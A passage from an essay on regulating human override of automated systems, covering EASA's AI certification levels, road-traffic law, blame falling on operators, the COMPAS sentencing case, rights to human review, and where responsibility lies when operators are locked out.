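| 3B | The AI has full authority | Has no involvement |

Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that EASA's first draft guidance had called Level 3A overridable and Level 3B non-overridable. A complete lockout therefore belongs at Level 3B. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's senior software expert, told the magazine that no level would fully escape human oversight, because people would always have to oversee the design. Overseeing the design can prevent faults that designers foresee, but it cannot correct a fault that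 appears in flight.

Issue 02 gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and even there it restricts how critical a machine-learning component can be. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will not initially accept components graded A or B in systems that learn from labelled examples, and it will accept only grade D in systems that learn from unlabelled data. A pilot's power to override a component is therefore not enough to justify using it for a critical function. EASA imposed the restrictions because of a lack of experience with machine learning, and it plans to revisit them. They do not affect Airbus's hard flight-envelope protection, which is conventional software.

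In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a proposed Issue 03, which covers Level 3 and includes flights where the user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for such flights. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts her. With delegated oversight, a separate automated system replaces the human monitor. According to the post, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14.

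Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings. EASA has some freedom because aviation rules only have to take that article into account. An independent checker may protect passengers better than a bored remote operator, but it is more clearly described as a replacement for human oversight than as a form of it.

Under the proposal, EASA could also lower the assurance level it requires by one step if an AI system demonstrably made flying safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails without counting the accidents it prevents.

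None of this is binding yet. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a formal 2025 rule proposal that prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still listed who is responsible under advanced automation among the questions authorities should ask.

### Cars and their drivers

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), which binds most European countries but not the United States, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Read strictly, this would forbid a car from blocking a lane change. Since 2016, an amendment has accepted systems that influence driving if they comply with UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A system that complies with the regulations therefore satisfies the convention without an override, but the regulations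 themselves may require one. For example, the UN regulation on automatic emergency braking in cars requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking.

Under a second amendment, in force since July 2022, a car counts as meeting the requirement for a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with national law. The exception applies only within the country that passed that law, so a driverless car that is legal in one country may not be allowed into another.

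The United States has no general federal rule that a driver must be able to override a car. But many federal safety standards assume that a person will operate a steering wheel and pedals, which makes it difficult for a car without them to comply. In 2022, the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls, but other standards still referred to such controls. A manufacturer that cannot comply may apply for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025, NHTSA said it would speed up these exemptions and rewrite several of the standards. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

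### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a locked machine makes a mistake, the blame often falls on the nearest operator, even one who could not have prevented it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where much of the press coverage focused on the operators' errors rather than on how the automation had shaped what they saw and did.

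In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its test drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

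Vasquez could have braked, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had relied on her to watch a machine that usually needed no help, which people are known to do badly. Elish's cases do not show how often blame falls on the wrong person, and official inquiries sometimes consider more causes than the press does. The commission on Three Mile Island, for example, also criticised the plant's owner, its supplier and the regulator.

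A lockout can protect operators from this kind of blame or expose them to more of it. If an agency's written procedures make clear that a clerk has no part in d3, nobody can reasonably accuse her of failing to correct it. But if she must still sign the final decision as her own, she appears responsible for something she could not change.

Lawmakers can also shift responsibility explicitly. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and responsibility passes to the company that obtained authorisation for the system. The person is still responsible for things such as insurance, and for driving properly after the car has given them enough warning to take over. This matches the division of labour much better than making the person responsible for the whole journey.

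### When required oversight protects a bad algorithm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, as experiments on human checking suggest. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person is then held responsible for the algorithm instead of the agency and its supplier.

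In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge cited risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could not examine how the program worked because that was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the scores had not been "determinative" and judges could disagree with them.

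*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter on the case, argues that this safeguard is inadequate. A judge who does not know the reasons for a score cannot know how much weight to give it, so her freedom to disagree is of little use. The chapter instead proposes gatekeeping, in which an organisation uses a tool only after showing that the tool takes the right considerations into account in the right way.

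Green proposes something similar for government. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

His argument does not favour lockouts as such, because an agency that cannot show that its human checks work has not shown that its algorithm is good enough to run without them. But his proposal would make a lockout easier to judge, since the agency could no longer use an ineffective reviewer to make a weak algorithm look acceptable. The agency should have to meet the same test for a lockout, with evidence on both the false override rate and the machine's errors.

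### The case for a right to human review

Green's first objection concerns what human oversight achieves, but some legal scholars defend human review for reasons that do not depend on accuracy. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge significant automated decisions, partly because a fair process respects their dignity. A woman who loses her benefits may want to give her account to someone who can understand it and has to answer it. If the agency gives her no chance to do so, it treats her as a case to process, even if its decision is correct.

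Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that in a democracy, the people who pass judgment should also be liable to face it. A program cannot stand trial as a judge could, so on this view its verdict lacks something, however accurate it is.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that the usual arguments justify a general right to a human decision, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. This is a serious objection where human judgement is slow, biased or inconsistent, because having a human decide does little for a prisoner's dignity if the judge mistakenly detains someone an accurate program would have released.

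The dignity argument is strongest for decisions that judge a person or depend on her account of events. It has little force against automatic systems such as airbags and anti-lock brakes. Even where it applies, it supports giving the affected person a review, but not letting every operator change every output. An agency can therefore bar its front-line clerks from changing outputs and still provide a reviewer for anyone who asks.

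Review on request may also improve accuracy where routine checking reduces it. In the break-even example, the checker caught half of the machine's errors but wrongly changed one correct output in 100, which raised the number of errors in 10,000 cases from 100 to 149. Suppose the machine's 100 errors are wrongly refused claims, and she reviews only disputed claims, which come from 80 of the people wrongly refused and 120 others. She corrects 40 errors and adds about one, so the total falls to about 61. She adds so few because she never sees most of the correct decisions. She also hears facts from the claimant that the software may not have had.

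These figures are invented. The benefit depends on people knowing how to object. If only 10 of the 100 people dispute their refusals, the reviewer corrects about 5. The agency therefore has to tell people that software made the decision, give the reasons in plain language and let them respond without hiring a lawyer. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, because a reviewer who only confirms the software's output neither corrects errors nor treats people with dignity.

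### What the operator and the organisation each owe

A locked-out operator should be responsible for her own part of the work, including the accuracy of anything she enters into the machine. If she notices an obvious error in d3, she should report it, and the organisation should give her a quick way to do so and protect her from punishment for using it. It should not discipline her for missing an error it told her not to look for.

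The organisation that chose the lockout should be responsible for the outputs, because it took away the operator's ability to correct them. It cannot pass this responsibility to the machine. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

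The manufacturer may share the liability. An EU directive that member states must apply from December 2026 treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover every harm, and a person who wrongly loses a benefit usually has to rely on an appeal or public law instead.

Before it installs a lockout, an organisation should record who chose it, what evidence showed that overrides did more harm than good, and who can reverse an output or stop the system. It should not expect a clerk to take responsibility for the resulting decisions if nobody in the organisation is willing to sign that record. It should also keep the machine's outputs, even if operators never see them, because an injured person or a court may later need them.
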